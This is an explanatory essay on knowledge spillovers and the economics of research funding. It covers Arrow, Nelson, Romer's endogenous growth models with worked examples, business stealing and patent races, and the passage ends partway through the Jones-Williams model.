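# Knowledge spillovers, economic growth and the case for supporting research

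## What makes an idea different from other goods?

A knowledge spillover is knowledge from one party's research that raises the productivity or research output of others who do not pay for it. When one company shows that a new kind of battery works, for example, its competitors learn which approach is worth trying. Economists care about spillovers for two reasons. Discoveries that everyone can build on may be the reason income per person keeps rising from one generation to the next. And a firm will probably do less research than society would want if much of the benefit goes to others, which is the usual argument for publicly funding research.

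### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if one person's use leaves no less of it for others. It is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, by law, secrecy or technical means. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a founding paper of modern growth theory, pointed out that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the legal system. For example, a law against copying a computer program can make the program excludable, but the program remains nonrival because copying it leaves the original intact.

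| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | A factory; a worker's ability to add | A space in a shopping-centre car park |
| Nonrival | The code of a computer program; in part, the design of a new product | The findings of basic science |

A space in a car park counts as non-excludable because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Goods that are neither rival nor excludable, such as the findings of basic science, are public goods, and a private seller has no way to charge for them.

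Growth theorists are most interested in designs. A design is nonrival, since any number of factories can use it at once, but it is only partly excludable. A patent can stop a competitor from making the same product, but to get one, the inventor has to publish how the invention works. The competitor's engineers can then read the patent and look for another way to achieve the same result.

Human skill is more like a factory than an idea, because a person who can add cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it. Skills also die with their owner, while a scientific law or a blueprint survives, so ideas, unlike skills, can accumulate without limit per living person. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on US government support for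 computing research, notes that knowledge can still be expensive to pass on, as when teaching someone differential calculus. Once people have learned it, however, they can all keep using it without wearing it out.

The line between excludable and nonexcludable knowledge has moved over time. In 1959, the economist Richard Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a natural substance. Nelson (2006) wrote in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* that he had been wrong about that. An American court had decided early in the twentieth century that purified adrenaline was patentable because adrenaline never occurs pure in nature, and by 2006 applicants were using similar reasoning to patent isolated genes.

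### Why ideas bring increasing returns

A firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory and doubling its workforce, without needing a second design. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte computer disk drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes "2 trillion megabytes", but 2 trillion is the number of bytes.) With two factories and 200 workers, it makes 4 million megabytes a year from the same design.

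Now suppose that the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. With every input doubled, including the engineering, it would produce 200,000 of these drives, or 6 million megabytes. That is three times the original output from twice the inputs. Even if the extra hours had yielded a drive of only 21 megabytes, output would have slightly more than doubled, to 4.2 million megabytes.

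In symbols, let A stand for the nonrival inputs (the ideas) and X for all the rival ones, and let F(A, X) be output. Copying the factory and its staff m times gives

F(A, mX) = m F(A, X),

and if better ideas are worth anything at all, then for any m above 1

F(mA, mX) > m F(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The argument requires X to include every rival input. It still holds if no one could find a second site or workforce just like the first, because the equations describe what would happen if someone did.

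Increasing returns conflict with the textbook model in which competition pushes the price of a good down to its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. At that price the disk-drive firm takes in just enough to pay its workers and the interest on its factory, with nothing left for the engineers. If the engineers' 10,000 hours had cost $50 each (an invented figure), the firm would be $500,000 short. To recover that money within a year, it would have to charge $5 above marginal cost on each of its 100,000 drives, which it can do only while it can keep others from selling the same drive for less. More generally, under constant returns to the rival inputs, paying each of them what it adds to output uses up all the output, so any payment for A would put the firm at a loss.

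Firms that live by selling new designs therefore need some market power, the ability to hold a price above marginal cost. Society also loses from this, because some buyers who would have paid the cost of making a drive go without one, even though using the design once more costs nothing.

### Two ways in which value escapes the inventor

Even an inventor with a patent rarely collects the full value of an invention. Part of it goes to other researchers who build on the work, and this unpaid benefit is called a knowledge spillover. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, imagined tests showing that a metal resists high heat. A patent might make everyone who uses the metal for that purpose pay. But a second inventor who reads about the discovery and then examines chemically related metals is also using it, as are the people who benefit from what the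 second inventor finds. Arrow wrote that patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to charge all of them. Spillovers also arise in more applied work. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), the standard case is a firm whose improved product or process lets other firms "free-ride" on the discovery.

Another part of the value, uncaptured buyer surplus, stays with buyers because the inventor cannot charge each of them what the invention is worth to them. Arrow's analysis of cost-cutting inventions shows how this happens. In a made-up example, a product costs $60 to make and sells for $60 in a competitive market. Buyers want 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, so they buy 40.

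An inventor finds a way to make the product for $50 and licenses it to the producers. They will pay at most $10 a unit, because they can still use the old method at a cost of $60. The price stays at $60, so buyers are no better off, and the inventor collects the entire gain of $400.

A more radical inventor gets the cost down to $10. The most profitable royalty is now $45, which brings the price down to $55 and sales up to 45 units. The inventor collects $2,025, and buyers gain about $212 from the lower price without paying anyone for it. If developing the method would cost $2,100, the project is worth doing for society as a whole, but the inventor would lose money on it and will leave it alone. Arrow drew from this, tentatively, a bias against major inventions. (At a price of $10 buyers would take 90 units, so the royalty also destroys roughly $1,000 of value that nobody gets.)

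Buyers can gain from a new method through a lower price without any knowledge leaking out, and even a perfect patent would not remove those gains. Such gains still discourage research just as spillovers do, because a firm deciding on a project compares the cost with its own revenue and ignores what others gain. Unlike a saving on the price, knowledge that spills over can lead to further discoveries, because other researchers can build on it. A patent strong enough to cover imitators might recover some of the value lost to spillovers while raising the price to buyers.

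Economists measure the combined effect by comparing two rates of return. The private return is the yearly gain to the firm that funds the research, as a share of what it spent. The social return is the yearly gain to everyone, including that firm, as a share of the same spending. A firm that spends $1 million and earns an extra $100,000 a year has a private return of 10 per cent. If other firms and buyers gain a further $200,000 a year from the same work, the social return is 30 per cent. The social return is not always higher than the private return, because an innovator may merely take profit from existing producers or duplicate another team's work.

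### Nelson and Arrow on underinvestment

Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and a 1962 paper by Arrow gave the case for public support of research its classic form. Both men had connections with the RAND Corporation, a US research institute where a group of economists was studying how research and development works.

Nelson wrote about basic research, which aims at understanding rather than at a particular product. Its results are hard to predict and are often useful in distant fields, so a firm in one line of business can expect to profit from only a few of them. *Apresentação*, an introduction to a reprint of Nelson's paper, summarises his argument as being that private firms left to themselves would invest too little (Albuquerque, 2008). Nelson also saw that strong demand for an invention may not be enough to produce it. If the necessary science does not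 yet exist, the expected cost can exceed the expected revenue, and a firm will go ahead only where it can fill the gap cheaply. He thought universities were the best home for basic research because their researchers have reason to publish quickly.

Nelson's reasoning allows for an exception: a company with a broad range of products is more likely to be able to use whatever its scientists find. His example was Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new field with no practical goal and ended up with nylon. In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) found that French firms active in more industries between 2000 and 2006 devoted a larger share of their research spending to basic research, even after allowing for other differences between firms and industries. One would expect this pattern if firms do basic research to the extent that they can keep the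 results to themselves.

Arrow's paper covers invention in general, and he gave three reasons for expecting too little of it.

One difference is risk, because nobody can know beforehand what a research project will find. In other risky businesses people buy insurance, but a firm insured against the failure of its research would have much less reason to make it succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

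Ideas also have increasing returns in use, the property behind the disk-drive example. Since using an idea one more time costs nothing, the best price for it is zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. Arrow observed that a market economy pays for invention through property rights, and that precisely to the extent that these rights work, people use the resulting ideas too little.

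The remaining reason is that information is hard to own and sell. Using it in production tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them to their next job. Whoever buys it can reproduce it at little cost and compete with the seller. Arrow also described a "fundamental paradox" in which buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. A secure patent would solve this problem because the seller could safely show the invention. Where protection is incomplete, buyers have to guess, perhaps from the average value of similar information in the past, and they will overpay for some ideas and pass up others. Even a failed sale can reveal something useful because, according to the National Research Council's report, knowing that something can be done is an important step towards finding out how.

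Arrow thought these problems were worst for basic research, whose only use is in further research. An idea that goes into another idea is harder to value and to charge for than one that goes into a product. A firm can profit from basic research mainly by keeping others from using it, which slows down everybody else's inventing. He concluded that a government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, would have to pay for part of research. He found it very hard to say how much it should pay. The best he could suggest was to look at past rates of return on research and spend more if they had been above the general rate of return in the economy, and less if below.

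The argument is that private firms will do too little basic research, not that they will do none. The National Research Council makes this point in reply to the objection that companies do pay for some. Nelson's own later doubts are more serious. Rereading the two papers in 2006, he still agreed with most of what he had written, but he thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly, as though inventors could attach probabilities to outcomes that in practice they often do not even imagine. He had also come to think that calling universities a "response to market failure" explains little about how they work or why science advances in them. These are good reasons not to expect this kind of theory to give a precise figure for the right amount of research, but they are not much reason to think that private firms would do enough.

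### Technology in Solow's growth model

Nelson and Arrow asked how much research a market economy does, which is a separate question from what research contributes to the growth of the whole economy. The standard model of growth at the time explained little about where new technology comes from.

Robert Solow published that model in 1956. In it, output depends on capital, labour and the level of technology, and people save a fixed share of their income, which becomes new capital. More machines per worker mean more output per worker, but each addition helps less than the one before. *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (Romer, 1994) uses a benchmark for a simple version of the model in which doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by only about 32 per cent. The saving needed to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers, however, doubles. Eventually saving is just enough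 to keep machines per worker constant, and income per person stops growing. After that, only better technology can keep it rising, and technology improves for reasons outside the model.

Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. To calculate its growth, they take the growth of output per worker and subtract the part that growth in capital per worker can explain. Nelson's 1959 survey, *The Economics of Invention*, reported Solow's finding that more capital per worker explained only 13 per cent of the rise in US output per worker between 1910 and 1950. The other 87 per cent was not all due to invention, since it also includes the effects of better-qualified workers and a better allocation of resources. The effects of capital and invention are also hard to separate, because most inventions raise output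 only once somebody has built them into new equipment. Later studies attributed more of the growth to capital and labour, though Romer judged in 1990 that technological change had surely been important too.

In Solow's model, technology is nonrival and free to every firm. Nobody earns anything by improving it, so nobody has a reason to spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive. In Romer's 1990 model, firms can profit from such work.

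## How can shared knowledge keep income growing?

Four years before that model, Romer tried to explain growth without giving firms any market power. He had started developing his theory of endogenous growth, in which technology improves because of people's choices, as a PhD student in the early 1980s, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2018* (2018). His 1986 model explains how shared knowledge can stop growth from fading, but it has a flaw that led him to bring in market power.

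### When one firm's investment helps every firm

Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, assumed that firms invest in knowledge and cannot keep all of it to themselves, so each firm's investment makes the others more productive too. Textbooks often use a simpler version in which firms buy machines and learn by using them. Montes and Stizi (2026), in *Endogenous growth, externalities and social planner*, illustrate this version with two firms. When one buys more machines, the whole economy gains experience, and the other firm becomes more productive without changing anything.

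In symbols, firm j produces

Y_j = A(K) F(K_j, L_j),

where K_j and L_j are its own machines and workers, and the level of technology, A(K), depends on all the machines in the economy, K. In the benchmark version of Solow's model, doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by about 32 per cent. The same is true here of a small firm that doubles its machines while the others do not, because it hardly affects K. But suppose that every firm doubles its machines and that the added experience raises A by 52 per cent, an invented figure that makes the spillover exactly offset the diminishing returns. Output per worker then rises by a factor of 1.32 × 1.52, or about 2. Each firm still faces diminishing returns, but the economy as a whole does not.

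Output is now proportional to capital, so Y = BK, where B is a constant. If people save a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sB − d. When B is 0.3, people save 20 per cent of output and 4 per cent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for ever. If people save 25 per cent instead, growth rises to 3.5 per cent and stays there, whereas in Solow's model extra saving speeds up growth only for a while. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, points out that this equation was a rediscovery. John von Neumann published an early version in 1945, and Solow analysed the case in 1956.

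Romer's version has an even stronger spillover. In one of his examples, a firm with knowledge k produces k^ν K^γ, where K is now the total knowledge of all firms and ν + γ is greater than 1. With ν = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, a firm that adds 1 per cent to its own knowledge gets 0.75 per cent more output, but if all firms do the same, output rises by 1.25 per cent. Each firm treats the total as given, so it ignores the other 0.5 percentage points. Its private gain is only 60 per cent of the gain to society, so it does too little research.

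The remedy is a corrective subsidy, a payment set so that a firm's private gain from research matches the gain to society. In this example the government would have to pay 40 per cent of the cost of research, a share given by γ/(ν + γ). Firms could in principle solve the problem themselves by agreeing to do more research, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and new firms could benefit from the results without joining.

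When ν + γ is above 1, each additional unit of knowledge becomes more valuable as knowledge accumulates, and growth can speed up. Romer kept growth from accelerating without limit by assuming diminishing returns in research itself, which limit how fast knowledge can grow. In his example, a modest effort over 20 years might produce the knowledge needed for usable fusion power, but no amount of spending was likely to produce it within a year.

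Romer thought that history showed growth accelerating. In the Netherlands, the most productive country of the eighteenth century, output per hour worked hardly changed between 1700 and 1785. Britain then took the lead, with growth of 0.5 per cent a year until 1820 and 1.4 per cent from 1820 to 1890. The United States followed with 2.3 per cent a year from 1890 to 1979. However, the evidence for acceleration comes largely from the early part of the record. In a statistical test, Romer found a rising trend in the growth of American income per person since 1800, but not when he used only the decades after 1870.

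Comparisons between countries also suggested that diminishing returns are weaker than in Solow's model. In 1960 output per worker in the Philippines was about a tenth of the American level. Paul Romer calculated in 1994 that if the two countries had the same technology, the United States would have needed a saving rate about 30 times that of the Philippines to grow at the same pace, because it already had so many more machines per worker. The American investment share was at most twice as high, yet poor countries were on average growing no faster than rich ones. Spillovers could explain this, but so could education. Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil had shown in 1992 that counting education as a kind of capital reduces the factor of 30 to about three, which is close to the actual differences in total investment, including schooling.

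### Why Romer gave up his first model

In the same 1994 article, Romer described a step in his 1986 model as "sleight of hand". He had treated a firm's own research results as a rival input, like its machines, so to double its output, a firm had to double its research as well as its machines and workers. This is wrong because the disk-drive firm can double its output without a second design.

Firms in the 1986 model do research on purpose, but they can afford it only because Romer mistakenly counted the results as rival. Once the results are treated as nonrival, paying for machines and workers at competitive prices uses up all of a firm's revenue and leaves nothing for research. Firms would then need market power to fund it.

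In the 1970s growth theorists had no convenient way to describe an economy with many firms that each have some market power. Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz provided one in 1977 with a model of consumers who like variety, and William Ethier later adapted it to firms that use many different inputs. Romer built his 1990 model on their work.

### The three sectors of the 1990 model

The economy in Romer's 1990 model has a research sector, a machine sector and a final-goods sector. Researchers use existing knowledge to design new types of machine. Each machine maker buys a design with a permanent patent, builds that type of machine and rents it out. Final-goods firms combine the machines with labour to make a good that people can either consume or turn into more machines.

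The economy has a fixed amount of ordinary labour, L, and a fixed amount of skill from education and training, H. For simplicity, H can stand for the number of skilled people. H_A of them do research and the remaining H_Y work in final-goods production. A is the number of designs. If firms use the same quantity x of every type of machine, as they do in the solution, final output is

Y = H_Y^α L^β A x^(1−α−β).

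The exponents α and β measure how much skilled and ordinary labour matter for output. With both set to 1/3, doubling the number of machines of every existing type raises output by only 26 per cent, whereas doubling the number of types, with the same number of machines of each, doubles output. New ideas do not have diminishing returns in this model because each new type of machine is as useful as the first. Romer admitted that this is unrealistic, since it means that new machines never make old ones obsolete.

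New designs appear at the rate

dA/dt = δ H_A A,

where δ is a constant that measures how productive research is. An engineer today and one a century ago may have spent the same number of years in education, but today's engineer produces more because A is larger. Economists often write this knowledge production function more generally as dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, where R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much of any extra effort is left after duplication, and φ measures how strongly existing ideas help or hinder new ones. Romer set both of them to 1.

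### From the price of a machine to the growth rate

In the model, the number of skilled people who choose research depends on the value of a design, which in turn depends on the profit from the machine it describes.

**The price of a machine.** Building one machine takes η units of the final good. The machines do not wear out, so the yearly cost of supplying one is the interest on that investment, rη, where r is the interest rate. The owner of the patent has no direct competitor, but final-goods firms rent fewer machines when the rent is higher. The most profitable rent is

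p = rη / (1 − α − β).

With α and β at 1/3, the rent is three times the cost, so two thirds of the rent is profit. These values keep the arithmetic simple, but few real firms have such a large margin. In general, a share α + β of the rent is profit.

**The price of a design.** Many firms bid for each new design, and they push its price up to the present value of all the profits it will bring. If the profit is π a year for ever and the interest rate is constant, that value is

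P_A = π / r.

At an interest rate of 4.8 per cent, for example, a design that brings in $1 million a year sells for about $20.8 million. The machine maker's profit just covers the interest on what it paid for the design. Machine makers therefore have market power but earn only a normal return, and the money goes to the researchers.

A skilled person in research produces δA designs a year and earns P_A δA. In final-goods production, the same person would earn what one more skilled worker adds to output, αY/H_Y. People move to the better-paid job until the two wages are equal.

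Machine rents make up a share 1 − α − β of final output, and a share α + β of these rents is profit, so the profits on all designs together are (1 − α − β)(α + β)Y. Dividing by r gives the value of all existing designs, P_A A, and multiplying that by δ gives the research wage. Setting it equal to the wage in production,

δ (1 − α − β)(α + β) Y / r = αY / H_Y.

Y drops out of the equation, which leaves

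H_Y = Λ r / δ, where Λ = α / [(1 − α − β)(α + β)].

(Λ is a capital lambda and has nothing to do with the exponent λ.) The number of designs grows at the rate g = δH_A. Since the people in research are those who are not in production, this becomes

g = δH − Λr.

A higher interest rate means slower growth, because the profits from a design come in the future and are worth less today.

**Saving.** People lend only if the interest rate makes up for waiting. Romer used the standard formula

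r = ρ + σg,

in which ρ measures impatience and σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy people expect to be richer later, so they need a higher interest rate before they will give up consumption now. Putting this into the previous equation and solving for g gives the market growth rate,

g = (δH − Λρ) / (σΛ + 1).

The economy is then on a balanced growth path, on which designs, capital, output and consumption all grow at the same constant rate, g. The interest rate, the quantity of each type of machine and the division of skilled people between the two jobs stay the same. Romer solved the model only for this path and did not work out how an economy would reach it from a different starting point.

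### A worked example

Let α and β be 1/3, ρ be 0.02 and σ be 1, and let δH be 0.10, which means that the number of designs would grow by 10 per cent a year if every skilled person did research. Then

Λ = (1/3) / (1/3 × 2/3) = 1.5,

g = (0.10 − 1.5 × 0.02) / (1.5 + 1) = 0.028.

Income grows by 2.8 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. The share of skilled people in research is 0.028/0.10, or 28 per cent, and the interest rate is 0.02 + 0.028, or 4.8 per cent.

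Suppose this economy makes $900 billion of final goods a year. Skilled production workers and ordinary workers receive $300 billion each, and final-goods firms pay $300 billion to rent machines. The rent covers $100 billion of interest on the machines and leaves $200 billion of profit. At 4.8 per cent interest, that profit makes the existing designs worth about $4,167 billion in total. Researchers increase the number of designs by 2.8 per cent each year and sell the new ones for about $117 billion. Researchers are 28 per cent of the skilled people and production workers are the other 72 per cent, so both groups earn the same amount per person.

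The growth rate also depends on how many skilled people the economy has. If two such economies had always been fully integrated, δH would be 0.20, and growth would be 6.8 per cent rather than 2.8. If δH were 0.03 or less, research would be unprofitable and the economy would not grow. Adding ordinary workers does not change the growth rate, because it raises the wages of skilled people in research and production equally. Romer concluded that even a country with a huge population can gain from trade with countries that have many skilled people.

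As evidence, he cited the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff's study of patents in the early nineteenth-century United States. Patenting rose sharply in neighbouring counties after a canal opened or a river was dredged. This is good evidence that people invent more when they can reach a larger market, as the model requires, but it does not show whether a larger economy grows faster forever.

### Where the spillover enters

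The number of designs, A, appears in two of the model's equations. It is in the equation for final output because every design makes another type of machine available, and the patent lets its owner charge for that use. It is also in the equation for new designs because researchers learn from earlier work, and the patent gives its owner no control over that use. In Romer's example, nobody may make a patented widget without the inventor's permission, but anyone may study the patent application and use what they learn to design a "wodget".

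The price of a design, P_A, therefore reflects only the profits from renting out one type of machine. If researchers in the worked example had produced 1 per cent more designs in the past, each of today's researchers would be 1 per cent more productive, and their extra designs would sell for about $1.2 billion a year. All of that money would go to today's researchers rather than to the earlier inventors.

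The inventor also collects only part of what a new machine is worth to the firms that rent it, as in Arrow's example of the cheaper production method. For both reasons, the market growth rate in this model is lower than the rate that would be best for society.

### Growth as an assumption

Growth never fades in this model because the output of new designs is proportional to A, the stock of existing designs. Once the stock has doubled, the same number of researchers produce twice as many new designs a year, so the stock keeps growing by the same percentage.

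Growth at a constant rate would not last with any other value of φ. Suppose that the economy starts with growth of 2.8 per cent and the number of researchers stays the same. With φ = 0.9, the growth rate of A, the number of designs, would halve in about 360 years and keep falling towards zero. With φ = 1.1, A would become infinite in about the same time. If φ is below 1, skilled people would also have a reason to leave research, because their productivity would grow faster in making final goods than in making designs. Their leaving would slow growth further.

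Romer acknowledged in the 1990 article that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered whether research opportunities are running out to be an empirical question that this kind of theory could not answer. He chose φ = 1 because it simplified the mathematics and because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities were shrinking, although later evidence suggests that they were. He also thought that what happens in the very distant future matters little for how taxes, subsidies or education affect growth now. This defence is reasonable if φ is 0.9, since the change would be slow, but much weaker if φ is far below 1.

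Earlier economists had avoided the assumption. Romer recalled in 1994 that Arrow and William Nordhaus had both come close to a theory of endogenous growth in the 1960s but disliked a model that worked only if an exponent was exactly 1. They kept it below 1 and accepted that growth would eventually stop unless something outside the model kept it going. Romer was less worried because he had shown, while working on the 1986 model, that a more complicated version could keep growth finite even with an exponent somewhat above 1.

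Jones raises a different problem with Romer's 1990 model, which is that if research effort alone sets the growth rate of knowledge, income can grow for ever even if knowledge is a rival good. If knowledge had to be divided among workers, as machines are, and knowledge and capital each had an exponent of 1/3 in the production of final goods, knowledge growth of 2.8 per cent a year would still raise income per person by 1.4 per cent a year. So growth in the model does not depend on nonrivalry, the ability of many people to use an idea at once, though Romer considered it fundamental. Jones suggests in a footnote that nonrivalry may be the reason why the output of ideas depends on the whole stock of them. Even so, the 1990 model is better evidence for how markets reward research than for why growth lasts.

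### Subsidies for machines and for research

A government that wants faster growth could subsidize research or firms' purchases of machines. In the 1986 model, and in Arrow's earlier model of learning by doing, the choice hardly matters because knowledge is assumed to grow in step with capital. In the 1990 model, investing in machines and investing in research are separate decisions, and the two subsidies have very different effects.

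The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the worked example. The taxes that pay for the subsidies are lump sums, which do not depend on what people earn or buy.

| Change | Growth per year | Share of skilled people in research | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 28% | 4.8% |
| Machines 19% cheaper to build because of a subsidy | 2.8% | 28% | 4.8% |
| A 50% subsidy on top of researchers' pay | 4.0% | 40% | 6.0% |
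| 10% more skilled people | 3.2% | 29% | 5.2% |
| More patient savers (ρ = 0.01) | 3.4% | 34% | 4.4% |

The machine subsidy lowers η, the cost of building a machine, and η does not appear in the formula for growth. With a subsidy of 19 per cent, firms use more machines, which raises the profit on each design, and therefore research wages, by 11 per cent. But skilled people in production now work with more machines, so their wages also rise by 11 per cent, and nobody has a reason to change jobs. Once firms have built the extra machines, output is 11 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and it still grows at 2.8 per cent.

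Romer warned that the two effects cancel exactly only because of the equations he chose. With slightly different ones, a machine subsidy could draw skilled people into research or out of it, and we can't determine which from theory alone. He was more confident that anything that lowers the interest rate by making people more patient will speed up growth, because research costs money now and pays off later. He advised that a subsidy to machines may be a "very poor substitute" for a subsidy to research. In his example, if an economy has too many lawyers and too few engineers, making machines cheaper does little to change that.

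A research subsidy works because it raises pay in research but not in production. If the government adds 50 cents to every dollar that researchers earn from their designs, Λ falls from 1.5 to 1 in the formula, and growth rises to 4 per cent. The share of skilled people in research rises from 28 to 40 per cent. But moving that many people out of production immediately lowers the output of final goods by about 6 per cent.

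If governments find it hard to direct money to research alone, Romer's second choice was to subsidise education and training, which would increase the number of skilled people. This is less direct because, in the example, only four of every ten additional skilled people go into research, while the other six go into production.

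## Do markets do too little research, or too much?

In Romer's 1990 model the answer is too little, by a wide margin. Romer compared the market with an imaginary planner who assigns people and capital to their uses directly and counts every benefit of a new design, whoever receives it. On the planner's balanced growth path, income grows at

g* = (δH − Θρ) / (Θσ + 1 − Θ), where Θ = α / (α + β).

With the values of the worked example (α and β at 1/3, ρ = 0.02, σ = 1 and δH = 0.10), Θ is 0.5 and the planner's growth rate, g*, is 9 per cent a year, compared with 2.8 per cent in the market. The planner puts 90 per cent of skilled people into research, compared with 28 per cent in the market.

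### Where the missing growth comes from

The market formula, g = (δH − Λρ) / (σΛ + 1), differs from the planner's in two places. First, it has Λ instead of Θ. Λ equals Θ times the markup, the ratio of the machine's rent to its cost, which is 3 in the example. Because of the markup, the owner of a design collects only a third of what it adds to final output. In the economy that makes $900 billion of final goods a year, 1 per cent more designs would raise output by $6 billion with no extra capital, but their owners would receive only $2 billion. If researchers were paid the full $6 billion, Λ would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and growth would rise from 2.8 to 6 per cent.

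The planner's denominator also contains 1 − Θ instead of 1 because of the spillover. Researchers learn from existing designs, so a stock that is 1 per cent larger today stays 1 per cent larger for ever. That 1 per cent amounts to more designs as the stock grows, so the benefit of today's design grows at the rate g, and the planner discounts it at r − g rather than r. At 9 per cent growth the interest rate is 11 per cent, so a design that initially adds $1 million a year is worth $50 million with the spillover and about $9 million without it. Counting the spillover raises growth from 6 to 9 per cent.

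The model does not assign the markup and the spillover fixed shares of the lost growth, because the effect of correcting one depends on whether the other has already been corrected. Correcting the markup first adds 3.2 percentage points to growth, and then correcting the spillover adds 3. If we correct the spillover first, growth rises from 2.8 to 7 per cent, and correcting the markup adds only 2 points more.

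The 90 per cent is not a serious recommendation either. Moving that many skilled people out of production would immediately cut the output of final goods by almost half. The planner accepts this because, with φ at 1, the extra growth lasts for ever. If people disliked uneven consumption twice as much (σ = 2), the best growth rate would be 6 per cent and the market rate 1.75 per cent. The gap would still be large, but the planner would make a less drastic shift into research. More importantly, the model leaves out two reasons why a firm might do too much research: new machines can make old ones obsolete, and two teams can make the same discovery.

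### Business stealing

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with the historian Joel Mokyr, published a growth model in 1992 in which each new product drives out an old one. They wanted to explain how rich countries could grow so steadily while individual firms kept rising and failing. The scientific background to the award gives a simplified version of the model (Nobel Prize 2025).

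In this version the economy makes many products, each with a single producer who holds the patent on the best quality so far. Outsiders spend money on research, and one who succeeds can make the product at a quality q times higher, where q is greater than 1. From the next period the newcomer has the whole market. The old producer still owns a patent, but it is worthless, since nobody wants the old quality. The newcomer then faces the same danger. If the yearly profit is π and the chance of being overtaken in any year is z, the firm is worth roughly

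π / (r + z).

Outsiders do research up to the point where its cost equals the expected value of success. Each year a share z of all products improves, so the economy grows at the rate z(q − 1). With z at 10 per cent and q at 1.2, growth is 2 per cent a year. Growth is steady because there are many products, even though each producer can suddenly lose its profits.

Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from its product, and an outsider can make the product 20 per cent better, take over the market and earn $120 million a year. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance each year of being overtaken, those profits are worth 120/0.15, or $800 million, to the outsider. But $100 million of the yearly profit comes from the old producer, so society gains only $20 million a year, leaving aside what buyers gain. That gain continues after the outsider is overtaken, because the next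 version builds on the improvement, so it is worth 20/0.05, or $400 million. If the research costs $600 million, the outsider will go ahead, and society will lose $200 million.

The profit taken from the old producer is business stealing, a private gain that is not a gain to society. A spillover works against it, since the innovator ignores everything that happens after being replaced. Which of them is stronger depends largely on the size of the improvement:

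| Improvement in quality | Value to the innovator | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $800 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 100% | $1,333 million | $2,000 million |

Small improvements to profitable products are therefore the likeliest place to find too much research. The old producer has no such incentive to make them, because it would gain only $20 million a year from a 20 per cent improvement. Arrow had noticed this in 1962, and in the basic model it means that outsiders do all the research. (Later models give established firms reasons to improve their own products, as many do in reality.)

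Monopoly pricing is another reason markets may do too little research, as in Romer's model. The Nobel Prize background paper concludes that growth can be either too fast or too slow. However, its simplified model assumes improvements so large that the old product puts no limit on the price of the new one, and with that assumption its formulas always give too little research. Aghion and Howitt's original model has a fixed supply of skilled workers who either do research or make the product, so a high price cannot reduce their total employment. In that model, business stealing can outweigh the effects that discourage research, so markets can do too much of it.

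Replacement of this kind is common. In a typical year more than 10 per cent of American firms enter or leave the market, and output per worker tends to grow faster in industries where more firms close. Studies cited in the background paper attribute about a quarter of average TFP growth to entry and exit. These figures show that innovators often displace others, but they don't measure how much of the innovators' profit is a transfer.

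### Duplication

Aghion and Howitt drew on earlier work about patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the winner gets the patent. These races can attract too many firms even when the invention displaces nobody and its inventor collects its full value.

Suppose that an invention is worth $100 million, all of which goes to whoever patents it. Each laboratory that tries to make it spends $20 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success, whatever the others do. If several succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent. One laboratory produces an expected value of $50 million. A second raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth $25 million, more than the $20 million it costs. A third would raise the chance to 87.5 per cent, which is worth only $12.5 million, so society does best with two.

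In the market, four laboratories will enter the race. Each then has a 23.4 per cent chance of getting the patent, and the expected value of that chance, $23.4 million, is more than the $20 million it spends. A fifth laboratory would expect to lose money. The total expected gain after costs is about $14 million with four laboratories, compared with $35 million with two. The third and fourth enter anyway because much of their chance of winning is taken from the others.

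In the knowledge production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, the exponent λ reflects this waste. Doubling the laboratories from two to four raises expected discoveries by only 25 per cent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3. With no duplication, λ would be 1.

### Four distortions in one model

Research could be excessive in theory. To examine whether it is in practice, Jones and Williams, in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999, published in a journal in 2000), put the opposing forces into one model and chose its parameters to fit American data. They began with Romer's model but changed the equations so that the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost, could be realistic. Romer's version implies a ratio of about 3, while estimates were between 1.05 and 1.4.

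The four distortions are buyer surplus that inventors don't capture, knowledge spillovers, duplication, and creative destruction, which is the replacement of old products by new ones. To include replacement in a model of new varieties, Jones and Williams assumed that inventions arrive in clusters. In their example, a computer that controls a car engine makes the engine work better, but the manufacturer also has to buy redesigned parts that do the same job as the old ones. Each new kind of good comes with ψ such upgrades. The inventor profits from the new good and all the upgrades, although only the new good makes the economy more productive.

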